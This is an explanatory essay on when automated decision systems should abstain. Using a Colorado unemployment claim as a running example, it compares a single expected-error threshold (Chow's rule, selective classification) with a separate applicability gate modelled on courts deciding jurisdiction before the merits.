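# Abstention in automated decisions: settling whether a rule applies before deciding the case

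## Three reasons not to rule on a case

In automated decision-making, abstention means giving no ruling on a case. A system that applies a rule can answer yes, answer no or abstain, whether it is a statistical classifier that sorts insurance claims, a rule engine that controls access to files or a language model that reads a benefits statute. If the system also passes the case to a named decision-maker, usually a person, the abstention is called a referral, or often a deferral in the technical literature. Researchers have worked on classifiers with a "reject option" since at least 1970. Courts have a similar practice, since they ordinarily ask whether they have jurisdiction over a case before they consider its merits, meaning the question that the governing rule exists to answer. People still disagree about when a system should abstain, and their disagreement is hard to follow without knowing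 that the reasons for abstaining have little in common. A single claim for unemployment benefits can show how they differ.

### One claim for benefits

A worker in Colorado earns $35 an hour. Her employer cuts the rate to $25, calls the cut permanent and blames the budget. She quits within a week of the cut taking effect and claims unemployment benefits. The going rate for her job in the area is $32 to $38. Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) use this case in *Learning When Not to Decide*, a study of AI systems that adjudicate unemployment claims. Colorado's labor department gave them access to its training materials for the study.

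Unemployment insurance supports people who lose work through no fault of their own, so someone who quits needs a reason the law accepts. For a pay cut to count, Colorado requires that it was unreasonable and that the worker objected to it and did not accept the new terms. Suppose an automated system has only this rule. It might have to decline to decide a claim for any of three reasons.

Another rule may govern the claim. If the employer is a railroad, Colorado's rule does not apply, because Congress created a separate unemployment scheme for railroad workers in 1938. Section 363 of title 45 of the United States Code leaves them no right to unemployment benefits under any state's law. The useful next step is to send the claim to the Railroad Retirement Board, the federal agency that administers the scheme.

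A decisive fact may be missing. The account above doesn't show whether the worker objected to the cut. Her quitting within a week hints that she did, but she may have signed the new terms on Monday and left on Thursday over something else. The next step is to ask her and the employer. Afane and colleagues insist that an adjudicator who lacks enough evidence must seek more. They treat this as a procedural requirement, and more than a statistical trade-off between answering often and answering correctly. They give the example of Michigan, whose automated unemployment system wrongly accused over 20,000 residents of fraud in 2015. Its designers had not built it to detect when it lacked the information to decide a case, and many people had wages garnished or tax refunds seized before the errors were discovered.

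The answer may also be uncertain even when the facts are complete. Say the employer is a software company, the worker objected in writing, and the file covers every factor in the guidance: whether the cut applied only to her or to everyone in her class of job, the state of the economy, the employer's finances, and whether similar workers accepted the cut. Somebody still has to weigh these factors and decide whether a 29 percent cut was unreasonable, and two competent adjudicators could disagree. Gathering more facts won't settle the claim, so it needs judgment from a person with the authority to exercise it.

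Mixing up the remedies harms claimants. An agency that gathers more facts about the railroad worker's pay cut only delays her. Even an excellent judgment from its most experienced adjudicator about whether the cut was reasonable would not help her, because the agency has no power to act on it. If the agency forwards the software worker's claim to another body, that body will send it back.

### Why "does not apply" is a separate answer

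The railroad case should be kept separate from "no", because a "no" on the merits would mean that the rule governs the worker's claim and that she fails it, for instance because the pay cut was reasonable. Nobody has found that. There is a legal argument for answering "no", since the federal statute does deny her any right to state benefits, and a letter that told her so would be accurate. But whether she is owed benefits remains open, and if she reads the letter as a final refusal, she may never file with the body that could pay her.

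Something close to this happened to unemployed railroad workers in the 1930s, before Congress stepped in. According to the Railroad Retirement Board's account of the scheme's origins, a state would turn some workers down because they had lost their jobs while working in another state, or because their employers had paid the unemployment tax elsewhere. Some workers appeared to be covered in more than one state but qualified in none. Each refusal may have been defensible on its own, but the states had no body to which they could send these claims, so a worker who kept hearing "not ours" was in the same position as one whose claims had been denied.

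"Don't know" doesn't fit either, because it implies that the rule has an answer for this claim that more evidence or thought would uncover. The Colorado rule has no answer for the railroad worker, and once the file shows that her employer is a railroad, the system can report with full confidence that the rule does not apply.

Designers of rule engines have had separate words for this for some time. The standards consortium OASIS publishes XACML 3.0, a language for writing policies on who may open which file or use which service. An engine that follows the standard returns one of four results for each request: Permit, Deny, Indeterminate or NotApplicable. Indeterminate means the engine could not evaluate the request, for example because an attribute of the user was missing. The engine may then list the missing attributes, though supplying them might not be enough to satisfy the policy. NotApplicable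 means the engine holds no policy that applies to the request. OASIS's draft successor, *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), keeps all four results.

Other systems make fewer distinctions. *A decision-support system applied to Law* (2026) divides its undecided cases into "contradictory" ones, where several applicable rules give conflicting answers, and "indecisive" ones, where no rule in the rule base has triggered. The second category includes both cases that the rules do not govern and cases where the input lacks a fact that a rule needs. The proposed remedy is to update the rule base or the input data, but the railroad worker's claim would be in the wrong place even if Colorado's rules were correct and her file were complete.

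In XACML, a policy condition can only be true, false or impossible to evaluate, so the engine has no result for a request where all the facts are present but the answer is a matter of degree. It could not process the software worker's claim until somebody replaced "unreasonable" with a number.

### In what sense the gate is second-order

A rule's scope is the set of cases that the rule, or the system applying it, has authority to decide. An applicability gate is a step that checks whether a case is within scope before any work on the merits begins. This check is a second-order decision in the broad sense, meaning a decision about whether or how to decide.

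The term "second-order decision" has a narrower meaning in the essay that popularized it, *Second-Order Decisions* (Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit 1998, published in *Ethics* in 1999). There it means choosing a strategy, before any particular case comes up, for avoiding ordinary decisions or making them less burdensome. The essay notes that this is not quite a decision about decisions, whereas a second-order desire is a desire about desires. The strategies include rules, presumptions, routines, small reversible steps, picking at random and delegation. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit sort them by when they require effort. A firm rule takes a lot of thought in advance and very little when a case comes up ("High-Low"), whereas delegation takes little thought in advance and leaves a lot to somebody else later ("Low-High").

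On the narrow meaning, Congress made the second-order decision about railroad workers in 1938. A state agency makes another when it chooses to check every claimant's employer before looking at anything else. When the gate runs on a particular claim, it carries out a strategy that people have already chosen. The check is ordinary rule application, with right and wrong answers, but it can be difficult. Working out whether a firm that repairs track under contract counts as a railroad employer could take longer than working out whether a pay cut was fair. The gate is second-order because its answer settles who decides the claim, while leaving the worker's entitlement open.

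Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit explain such a strategy by starting from the idea that rational people try to minimize the sum of two costs, the cost of making decisions and the cost of errors. This describes the software worker's case well. The agency should ask a senior adjudicator to look at it if the errors she prevents would cost more than her time. It describes the railroad worker's case badly, because Colorado would have to give up her claim even if its own adjudicators were cheaper and more accurate than the federal board. In *Second-Order Decisions*, a later version of the essay, Sunstein (2023) leaves room for this when he notes that arrangements that divide authority may forbid people to take on certain decisions, however much they want to. A designer can build scope into a system as a prohibition, or can assign a cost to exceeding it and add that to the other costs. Much of the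 argument about abstention depends on this choice.

The essay also helps when the reasons overlap, as when a claim is missing the employer's name and the agency therefore cannot yet tell whether the claim is within scope. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit distinguish a rule with exceptions from a presumption. The two differ only when the decision-maker does not know whether the exception holds. Under a rule with exceptions ("apply Colorado law, except to railroad employment"), the agency must find out before it can decide the claim. Under a presumption ("treat the claim as Colorado's unless someone shows that the employer is a railroad"), it can decide without finding out. If few claimants work for railroads, the presumption would save many inquiries, but the agency would occasionally make a ruling it had no authority to make.

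### Predictor, selector, coverage and selective risk

Machine-learning researchers describe abstention with two functions. The predictor *f* takes a case *x* and returns an answer *f*(*x*). The selector *g*, which some authors call a rejector, takes the same case and returns 1 if the system is to rule and 0 if it is to decline. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, define the combined system so that its output is *f*(*x*) when *g*(*x*) = 1 and "don't know" when *g*(*x*) = 0. Two quantities then summarize how it performs:

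- coverage = P(*g*(*x*) = 1), the share of all incoming cases on which the system rules;
- selective risk = E[loss | *g*(*x*) = 1], the average loss on those cases, where the loss compares *f*(*x*) with the correct answer *y*.

If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, selective risk is the error rate among the cases the system accepts.

A system can usually buy a lower risk with lower coverage. Geifman and El-Yaniv took a neural network that labeled 93.5 percent of a standard set of small photographs correctly, ranked the photographs by the network's confidence score, and let it answer only above a threshold. They chose the threshold so as to guarantee, with 99.9 percent probability, an error rate of at most 1 percent. On fresh photographs the network then answered 78.6 percent of the time and was wrong on 0.92 percent of its answers. With a target of 5 percent it answered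 96 percent of the time. (Chow's rule, the classic way to set such a threshold, derives it from the costs of an error and of an abstention.)

Every photograph in this experiment belonged to one of ten classes, so every case had a correct answer *y* to score the network against. The railroad worker's claim has no *y* under Colorado's rule. The formula for selective risk therefore gives no value for a ruling on her claim until somebody assigns one, and how much a ruling without authority should count is a legal or political question that data cannot answer. The notation also has a gap like the one in XACML, because it uses a single output, "don't know", for every kind of abstention. Someone who receives that output cannot tell whether to forward the claim, telephone the employer or call in a senior adjudicator.

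### Ordinary-looking cases outside the rule

The machine-learning literature distinguishes reasons for abstaining, but it does so in terms of the model's training. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, describes two types. In ambiguity rejection, the system abstains because the model cannot reliably tell which answer is right for this kind of case. One cause is that cases with the same recorded features have turned out differently, which the survey says missing features may explain. So if a claim form never asks whether the worker objected, a classifier trained on those forms will register the missing fact as uncertainty about the answer. In novelty rejection, the system abstains because the case is too unlike the training data. Researchers also call such cases out-of-distribution, meaning that they come from a different statistical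 source.

Out-of-distribution sounds very much like outside the rule's scope. The two are independent, and all four combinations occur:

| | Inside the rule's scope | Outside the rule's scope |
|---|---|---|
| **Data familiar to the model** | A warehouse worker loses her job in a round of layoffs. The training data hold thousands of claims like hers. | A clerk quits a railroad after a pay cut. Except for the employer's legal status, her claim matches thousands in the training data. |
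| **Data unfamiliar to the model** | A worker loses a job in an occupation that did not exist when the training claims came in. State law covers her all the same. | Someone uploads an application for a fishing license to the benefits portal by mistake. |

A novelty check will probably stop the fishing license. It may also stop the claim from the worker in the new occupation, which the agency has full authority to decide. The railroad clerk's claim is the dangerous one. Her wages, dates of employment and reason for leaving resemble those in many earlier claims, so a novelty check won't flag it. If those features point clearly to one answer, an ambiguity check won't flag it either. And if the agency used to record misdirected railroad claims as denials, a model trained on its files could learn to deny them with high confidence.

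Hendrickx and colleagues describe an architecture in which a separate rejector filters cases and passes only those it accepts to the predictor. An applicability gate would sit in the same position. According to their survey, designers typically use such filters only to reject novel cases, because the filter can only compare a case with the training data. A gate for the Colorado rule needs information that the training data may not contain, such as the federal definition of railroad employment and a current list of the employers that meet it. A checklist of the merits would not supply this information either. The system built by Afane and colleagues lists the legal requirements for a claim and withholds a determination until the facts support all of them. If a railroad clerk objected to an unreasonable pay cut, the facts would support every item on a list of Colorado's requirements for pay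 cuts, and the system would rule on her case unless the list also included the requirement that Colorado law cover her employment.

### A thousand claims

Suppose an agency receives 1,000 claims and applies one state rule. Of these, 800 are in scope with complete facts, 120 are in scope but lack a decisive fact, and 80 belong to another rule. The uncertain claims are among the 800, and their number depends on the model and on how much doubt the agency will tolerate. Whether a claim lacks a decisive fact or belongs to the railroad scheme does not depend on the model.

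The first hypothetical system declines exactly the 120 incomplete claims and the 80 that belong elsewhere. It rules on the other 800 and gets 40 wrong, so its coverage is 80 percent and its selective risk is 5 percent.

Now suppose the same predictor is paired with a selector that responds only to doubt about the answer. We assume, generously, that it declines all 120 incomplete claims. It also declines the 80 most doubtful of the 800 claims in scope, which would have produced 20 of the 40 errors. It does not detect the 80 claims that fall under another rule, so it decides them all. Coverage is again 80 percent, with 720 rulings in scope and 80 outside it. An evaluator who excludes the 80 out-of-scope rulings because they have no correct answer under the rule will find 20 errors in 720 rulings, a selective risk of 2.8 percent, and will prefer this system to the other one. An evaluator who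 counts every ruling without authority as an error will find 100 errors in 800 rulings, or 12.5 percent.

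## The case for one threshold on expected error

The two evaluators disagree about how serious an error it is to rule without authority. On a view that goes back to the 1950s, that is all they need to settle. A system should refer a case when the expected loss from ruling on it is higher than the loss from referring it, and otherwise it should rule. The doubt may come from a missing fact, a vague standard or an employer that turns out to be a railroad. On this view, the source of the doubt can affect where the agency sends the claim, but not whether the system should rule.

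The view is most attractive when reviewers are scarce. Suppose an agency can review 50 claims a week by hand. If its reviewers are equally good at all kinds of claims, it should pick the 50 on which a ruling by the system would do the most expected harm. An agency that runs a separate check for each kind of doubt can easily do worse. It might send a claim with a 5 percent chance of error to a reviewer because a field on the form is blank, and let the system decide a claim with a 30 percent chance of error because the file is complete.

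### Chow's rule

The rule that applies this view came from work on machines that read print. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) treated reading smudged characters as a problem in statistical decision theory. Chow assigned weights to each type of error, to rejection and to correct recognition, and looked for the system with the lowest expected total. Highleyman (1962) spelled out the simplest version, in which every error carries the same penalty, every rejection carries a smaller one, and a correct answer carries none. Chow published a second paper in 1970.

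Set the cost of an error at 1 and the cost of a referral at *d*. For a case *x*, let *p*(*x*) be the probability of the likeliest answer. If the system rules, it should give that answer, and it will be wrong with probability 1 − *p*(*x*). So

- the expected cost of ruling is 1 × (1 − *p*(*x*)) + 0 × *p*(*x*) = 1 − *p*(*x*);
- the cost of referring is *d*.

Referral has a lower expected loss than answering when 1 − *p*(*x*) > *d*, or equivalently when *p*(*x*) < 1 − *d*. Chow's rule is to refer in those cases. No other selector can achieve a lower average loss with the same probabilities, because the average is taken over individual cases and the rule minimizes the expected loss in each one. When there are only two possible answers, *p*(*x*) can't fall below 0.5, so a system should never refer if *d* is 0.5 or more.

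If *d* is 0.2, the agency would accept five referrals to avoid one wrong ruling, and the threshold is 0.8. A claim scored 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.3 if the system rules and 0.2 if it refers, so it goes to a person. A claim scored 0.9 has an expected loss of 0.1 if the system rules and 0.2 if it refers, so the system decides it. *d* has to cover the reviewer's time, the claimant's wait and the reviewer's own mistakes, and the rule uses the same value for every claim.

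Errors need not all cost the same. Suppose a wrongful denial costs 1, a wrongful payment costs 0.3, and a referral still costs 0.2. If *q* is the probability that the claimant is eligible, denying the claim has an expected cost of *q* and paying it has an expected cost of 0.3 × (1 − *q*). Both exceed 0.2 only when *q* is between 0.2 and about 0.33, so the system should refer claims in that range, deny those below it and pay those above it. It should pay even a claimant with a 50% chance of being eligible, because the agency has set the cost of a mistaken payment at less than a third of that of a mistaken denial. The single threshold applies to expected cost, so the confidence required to decide a claim rather than refer it can differ between denying and paying.

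This argument assumes that the probabilities are known, but in practice a model estimates them. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimates contain errors. If only 75 percent of the denials that a model scores at 0.9 are correct, the true expected error of issuing one is 0.25, and a system with a threshold of 0.8 will issue denials that it should have referred. The paper proposed a separate threshold for each class, so that an agency with this problem could require a higher score for denials than for approvals. This change keeps the principle of limiting expected error, but the need for it shows how much the rule depends on accurate scores.

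### The trade-off between coverage and error

Take 1,000 claims, all within the rule's scope, with accurate scores. The model gives 500 of them a score of 0.99, 300 a score of 0.9 and 200 a score of 0.7. If the system decided them all, it would make about 5, 30 and 60 errors in the three groups. Raising the threshold removes the groups one at a time:

| Threshold | Coverage | Errors | Selective risk | Total cost if *d* = 0.2 |
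|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 100% | 95 | 9.5% | 95 |
| 0.80 | 80% | 35 | 4.4% | 75 |
| 0.95 | 50% | 5 | 1.0% | 105 |

The middle row has the lowest total cost, as Chow's rule predicts. An agency that assigned a lower cost to referrals would choose a row further down the table, and one with no reviewers to spare would choose a row further up.

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, study this trade-off directly. They plot risk against coverage and ask which points a learning algorithm can reach. A point with risk *r* and coverage *c* is achievable if some algorithm will, with high probability, produce a system that makes errors at a rate of at most *r* while ruling on at least a share *c* of cases. The boundary of the achievable region gives the best available trade-offs, and an agency can choose a point on it in several ways. It can assign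 a penalty to each referral, as Chow did. If it has few reviewers, it can cap the number of referrals and minimize errors under that cap. Or it can cap the error rate and rule on as many cases as possible. El-Yaniv and Wiener consider the question of which formulation is right ill-defined, because the answer depends on the application.

El-Yaniv and Wiener also studied the extreme case in which the system must never be wrong, where a threshold on a score is not the best way to select which cases to answer. They assume there is no noise, so one of the candidate rules is exactly right. The best strategy is then to keep every candidate rule that fits all the past cases and to answer only when all of them agree. For example, if an agency's old decisions are consistent with four readings of a statute, the system would decide a new claim only if all four readings led to the same result. With a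 finite number of candidate rules, the share of cases the system declines shrinks in proportion to 1/*m*, where *m* is the number of past cases. With infinitely many, the share may not shrink. For linear classifiers, El-Yaniv and Wiener construct a distribution of cases on which any system that guarantees zero errors must decline everything, so an agency that tolerates no errors may end up with a system that never decides a case.

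Less extreme targets can also leave many cases unanswered. On ImageNet, a large and difficult collection of photographs, Geifman and El-Yaniv set a network a target of 25 percent errors, and it answered 96 percent of the time. At a target of 10 percent it answered 65 percent of the time, and at 2 percent only 26 percent. The share a system can answer at a given target depends partly on the quality of its confidence score. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared the network's highest class probability with a score based on how much its output varied when they switched off parts of it at random. When the system answered 60 percent of the time, its error rate was 10 percent with the class probability and more than 20 percent with the alternative. The predictor had the same design in both cases, but the class probability was better at ranking the mistakes lowest.

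### A threshold with a guarantee

Chow's rule requires a value for *d*, and people often have no idea what it should be. For example, when an autopilot hands control back to the driver, few of us could say how bad that is as a fraction of a crash. Geifman and El-Yaniv, who give this example, prefer to fix a tolerable error rate and maximize coverage under it. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) observes that theorists had found the optimal strategy for the version with a penalty for abstaining, but had solved the version with an error limit only for special cases. The two versions are still closely related. In the table above, an agency that wants at most 5 percent errors will refer the claims scored 0.7 and decide those scored 0.9. Chow's rule would do the same for any *d* between 0.1 and 0.3, so the agency's error limit implies a rough value for *d* without the agency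 having to choose one.

To find the threshold, Geifman and El-Yaniv use labeled cases that were not used to train the predictor. Their algorithm sorts these cases by confidence, tries a threshold in the middle of the list and counts the errors above it. From that count it calculates an upper bound on the true error rate. If the true rate were as high as the bound, so few errors would be very unlikely. If the bound is under the target, the algorithm lowers the threshold so that the system can decide more cases. Otherwise it raises the threshold. With 1,000 cases the search takes ten steps. Any of the ten thresholds might appear to meet the target by chance, so the algorithm divides the permitted probability of failure among them.

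Suppose an agency wants 99.9 percent confidence, which leaves a 0.1 percent probability of failure in total and 0.01 percent for each step. At one of the thresholds, the system rules on 500 of the 1,000 claims and gets all 500 right. If the true error rate were *b*, the chance of 500 correct rulings would be (1 − *b*)^500, which falls to 0.01 percent when *b* is about 1.8 percent. The agency can therefore promise an error rate below 2 percent, but not one below 1 percent, even though it saw no mistakes at this threshold.

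The guarantee holds only if the labeled cases and all future cases come independently from the same distribution. A recession, an amendment to the statute, or a new online form that attracts different claimants could violate this condition. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection in Image Classification*, tested what happens when it is violated. They used Geifman and El-Yaniv's method to set thresholds for an image classifier with a target error rate of 15 percent. On fresh images from the original source, the error rate exceeded the target negligibly, if at all. When they corrupted the images, the guarantees began to fail.

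Even when the condition holds, the guarantee covers only the average error rate across accepted claims. If railroad workers file 1 percent of those claims, the system could mishandle every one of theirs and still meet the 2 percent limit.

### Catching errors rather than unfamiliar cases

Many designers of safety-critical systems add a monitor that rejects inputs unlike the training data. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that this is the wrong job for a monitor, and that it should reject the inputs on which the model is wrong. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs that it gets right:

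D_f = {*x* : *f*(*x*) = Ω(*x*)},

where *f*(*x*) is the model's answer and Ω(*x*) is the true one. A perfect monitor accepts everything inside this set and rejects everything outside it. "Scope" here has nothing to do with authority. Model scope changes whenever engineers retrain the model, whereas the scope of Colorado's unemployment rule changes only when somebody changes the law.

One of their complaints is that nobody can say exactly where unfamiliarity begins. They brightened a set of photographs in steps and watched a classifier's accuracy fall from 94 percent to 80, then 55, then 38. At the first step, the pictures already differ from the training data, yet the classifier still gets four out of five right, so a monitor that rejects them discards many correct answers. If the monitor's job is to catch errors, each picture has a clear status, because the classifier either got it right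 or didn't.

Guérin and colleagues also object that familiar inputs produce errors too. To measure how much this matters, they simulated a detector that identifies unfamiliar inputs perfectly, which they could do because they knew where each image came from. They tried it in 54 scenarios, which combined two network designs with 27 sets of unfamiliar images: pictures of things outside the model's classes, pictures they had brightened, blurred or pixelated, and pictures they had altered to fool the network. The detector did best on pictures of new things, but even there it missed more than 7 percent of the model's errors in most scenarios. On the altered pictures it missed more errors and also rejected many correct answers.

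The 7 percent figure depends on the mix of images, so it should not be applied to other settings. With new classes, the perfect detector catches every image from those classes but misses every ordinary mistake, so its score falls as such images become rarer. If 80 of 1,000 claims are of a kind the model has never seen and gets wrong, and the model also gets 5 percent of the other 920 wrong, the perfect detector catches 80 of the 126 errors and misses 46, or 37 percent of them. Guérin and colleagues' case is therefore stronger when new kinds of input are rare.

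Jaeger and colleagues take the argument further and call for every method of detecting a classifier's failures to be judged by the same measure. They observe that four research communities claimed to work on detecting failures, but each used its own tests and seldom compared its methods with the others'. Some of these tests also rewarded techniques that made the classifier worse, because a technique could add obvious mistakes and then earn a high score for detecting them. They recommend the area under the risk-coverage curve, which averages the error rate on accepted cases over all possible thresholds. Under this measure, a method gains nothing by creating errors that it can later detect.

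Jaeger and colleagues reran one published comparison to show the difference. ConfidNet trains an extra network to estimate how far to trust the classifier. Its inventors had reported that it beat a simple baseline, which averages the classifier's output over many runs with parts of the network switched off. Jaeger and colleagues confirmed that ConfidNet was better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But the baseline also made the classifier more accurate, and it scored better on the combined measure for ordinary test images from both collections.

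Their main study compared thirteen confidence scores on six collections of images, including wildlife photographs and biomedical images. The tests covered ordinary images, corrupted images, unfamiliar varieties of known classes and entirely new classes. No method from the literature beat the classifier's highest class probability across the whole range. Specialized detectors of unfamiliar inputs did best on new classes from a very different source, but their advantage mostly disappeared elsewhere. One such detector measures an image's distance from the training images in the network's internal representation. On digits the researchers held out of training, its average error rate across thresholds was 12.4 percent, compared with 14.7 percent for the highest class probability. On wildlife photographs of an unfamiliar kind within known classes, the detector's rate was 17 percent, compared with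 7 percent for the highest class probability.

Another result from Jaeger and colleagues supports the idea that a system need not identify the source of its uncertainty. Researchers commonly separate uncertainty caused by noise in the data from uncertainty caused by gaps in what the model has learned, with a measure for each. The team expected the second measure to do better on new kinds of image. It didn't, and they concluded that they could not distinguish the two types in their experiments. If a system can't reliably identify why it is uncertain, a rule that needs only the amount of uncertainty has a practical advantage. Neither measure was designed to detect a lack of authority, though, so the result can't show that legal scope is equally hard to identify.

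Both papers, from 2022 and 2023, concern classifiers that choose from a fixed list of answers. In *Leveraging Data to Say No*, Sarkar, Li and colleagues (2026) also use the area under the risk-coverage curve, but for models that write captions for images. They accept that the highest class probability is the best possible score when it is calibrated, meaning that answers with a score of 0.9 are right 90 percent of the time. But a caption is one of an unlimited number of possible sentences, many of them equally good, and a calibrated probability is often unobtainable. They use a second model to score how well the caption matches the image, and correct that score using a library of other captioned images. An agency whose system writes its determinations in free text would face the same difficulty before it could apply Chow's rule.

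### A claim outside the rule, scored 0.97

Suppose a model trained on Colorado claims gives "deny" a probability of 0.97 for the railroad clerk who quit after a pay cut. With *d* at 0.2 the threshold is 0.8, so the system denies her claim, as it would for any *d* above 0.03. A threshold of 0.98 would send her claim to a reviewer, but it would also send every in-scope claim with a lower score, and the system would still deny another railroad clerk's claim that scored 0.99.

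The score may be accurate among claims that Colorado's rule governs, where 97 percent of those with her features may well end in denial. But Chow's rule requires the probability that a ruling on *her* claim would be correct, which is zero if Colorado has no authority to rule.

Defenders of the single threshold can reply that the mistake lies in the bookkeeping. If a ruling outside the rule's scope is wrong, the agency should count it as an error and let the threshold do its work. The experiments on images already do this. Guérin and colleagues treat a classifier as wrong by definition on a picture of something outside its classes, and Jaeger and colleagues score such pictures as failures too. Let *s* be the probability that a claim is outside the rule's scope, given everything the system knows about it, and let *p* be the probability that the system's answer is right if the claim is inside.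 If a ruling without authority costs 1, like any other error, then

expected cost of ruling = *s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *p*).

Once the system knows that the clerk's employer is a railroad, *s* and the expected loss are both 1. The loss from referral is 0.2, so the system refers her case. The defenders thus get the right result with a single threshold and no separate theory of authority.

They did need to know about the employer. Suppose the system's only information is that 8 percent of all claims belong to another scheme. For the clerk's claim the expected cost is 0.08 + 0.92 × 0.03, or about 0.11, which is still below 0.2, so the system denies the claim. It would refer her only if *s* rose above roughly 0.18. A heavier penalty does not make up for the missing information. If a ruling without authority costs 3 instead of 1, the 8 percent risk alone adds 0.24 to the expected cost of every claim,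 so the system refers all of them, including the 92 percent it had authority to decide.

The reply therefore depends on the same information that an applicability gate would need, such as a list of railroad employers. The agency needs past claims marked as outside the rule, rather than filed among the denials, to estimate *s* and to check how often the system rules on claims it has no authority to decide. It also has to decide how bad an unauthorized ruling is compared with an ordinary mistake. The researchers in the image experiments knew which pictures were foreign because they had added them, but an agency has to work out from the law and the employer's status whether a claim falls outside the rule. Once it has established that the employer is a railroad, the score of 0.97 no longer matters, because with *s* at 1 the expected loss is 1 whatever the value of *p*.

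## The case for settling applicability first

People who favor a separate gate want every system to settle whether the rule governs a case before it evaluates the merits. They can accept that a single threshold reaches the same result when somebody supplies the right probability and penalty. But they object that it treats lack of authority as a risk the system may take whenever the expected benefit is large enough.

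### A correct answer from the wrong body

Suppose Colorado's system denies the clerk's claim, and the Railroad Retirement Board would have denied it too. On the argument from authority, Colorado's denial is still invalid, because Congress gave the decision to the Board. Similarly, a retired judge who reads the file in a pending case and reaches the right verdict hasn't decided the case. If loss depends only on the outcome, however, Colorado's system did no harm and saved the Board some work.

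The argument for settling applicability first rests on the difference between accuracy and authority. An agency can become more accurate by collecting data or hiring better adjudicators, but it can get authority only from whoever is entitled to grant it. Being confident on the merits, whether at 0.97 or 0.9999, therefore doesn't give an agency the power to decide a case. Engineers impose a similar limit when they declare in advance the conditions in which a car may drive itself (its operational design domain).

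An unauthorized ruling can also do harm that doesn't show up in a count of right and wrong outcomes. The clerk loses a hearing before the body that could pay her, and the ruling overrides the division of labor Congress chose. Congress isn't a party to her claim and will not appeal, so an agency that set its penalties by looking at complaints would probably set the penalty for unauthorized rulings too low.

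### Jurisdiction before the merits

American federal courts have worked out this argument in detail. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Steel Co. v. Citizens for a Better Environment* (1998). A federal statute required companies that use certain hazardous chemicals to file annual reports. A small Chicago manufacturer had filed none since 1988. It filed the overdue reports after an environmental group complained, and the group then sued. The merits question was whether the statute allows private suits over purely past violations. The jurisdictional question was whether the group had standing, which requires, among other things, an injury that a favorable ruling would remedy.

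In *Steel Co.*, Justice Stevens wanted to dismiss the suit on the merits without deciding standing. Every federal court of appeals had by then approved this kind of shortcut, called hypothetical jurisdiction, according to *Hypothetical Statutory Jurisdiction and the Limits of Federal Judicial Power* (Stillman, 2016). A court could assume that it had jurisdiction and go straight to the merits if the merits question was easier and the party that would win on the merits would also win if the court lacked jurisdiction. The manufacturer in *Steel Co.* would win either way.

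Justice Scalia, writing for the Court, rejected the shortcut. Jurisdiction is the power to declare the law, he reasoned, so a court without it can only say so and dismiss the case. If the court goes on to interpret a statute, it acts beyond its powers. The result is "nothing more than a hypothetical judgment", which amounts to an advisory opinion, something federal courts may not give.

The Court then considered each remedy the group had requested, in a passage that Leagle reproduces. Civil penalties would go to the United States Treasury, not the group. An order letting the group inspect the company's records might deter future violations, but the group had not alleged that any were coming. A declaration that the company had broken the law was worthless because nobody disputed it. Since none of these remedies would repair the harm from the late reports, the group lacked standing. The Court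 ordered the lower courts to dismiss the complaint and left open whether the statute allows suits over past violations.

A designer who wanted to minimize costs would be unlikely to choose this rule. Stillman explains that the parties cannot waive an objection to jurisdiction, and a court must raise the issue itself if they overlook it. Even if the defect is discovered on appeal, after a long and expensive trial, the court has to dismiss. In 1804 the Supreme Court set aside a judgment at the request of the plaintiff who had lost, although he himself had failed to show why the case belonged in federal court. In an 1884 case, the defendants moved the suit into federal court, lost at trial, then objected that the court had no jurisdiction and won on that point. Courts accept these results because limits on jurisdiction protect people outside the case. Congress uses them to check unelected judges,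 and the states rely on them to keep cases that belong in their own courts.

Justice Breyer (1998), in *Steel Company v. Citizens for a Better Environment*, agreed that jurisdiction should "often and typically" come first, but not "always". He asked whom it helps to have judges puzzle over an intractable jurisdictional question when the same party would win regardless. This is the single-threshold view applied to courts, and it is a serious point because judges' time is scarce.

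Stillman replies that the same party may win on either ground, but with different consequences. A plaintiff whose suit is dismissed for lack of federal jurisdiction can often take it to a state court, whereas a judgment on the merits may block a second suit. The two sides may also litigate whether a judgment can block anything if the court never established its jurisdiction, which uses up some of the time saved in the first case. Stillman doesn't measure how often this happens, so the net saving remains a matter of judgment.

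### How firm the order is

*Steel Co.* puts jurisdiction ahead of the merits. Two later Supreme Court cases deal with the order among threshold questions. *Ruhrgas* (1999) let a federal court dismiss a suit for lack of power over the defendant before settling whether it had power over that type of case. *Sinochem* (2007) let a federal court dismiss a suit because a foreign court was the more suitable place for the dispute, again before settling its own jurisdiction. Neither kind of dismissal decides the merits, so a court can start with whichever threshold question is easiest.

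An agency has less use for this freedom than a court has, because an agency that refers a claim must name the next decision-maker, which a court dismissing a case need not do. Suppose a worker files in Colorado but did all her work in Utah, for a track-repair firm that may or may not count as a railroad employer. Colorado can quickly establish that the claim isn't its own. To tell her where to go, it has to answer the harder question of whether the firm is a railroad employer. If it is, she belongs with the federal board, and if it's an ordinary employer, she belongs with Utah.

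Lawyers use "abstention" more narrowly than machine-learning researchers do. They mean that a court declines or postpones using jurisdiction it has. Under the *Pullman* doctrine (1941), a federal court facing a constitutional challenge to an unclear state law can wait for the state courts to interpret that law, since their reading may remove the constitutional question. Under *Younger* (1971), federal courts generally refuse to halt a state criminal prosecution that is already under way. A court without jurisdiction must dismiss the case, whereas a court that abstains is making an exception to its ordinary duty to decide the cases it has power to decide. *Pullman* abstention is closer to the software worker's claim than to the railroad clerk's, because the first decision-maker has authority but somebody else is better placed to answer.

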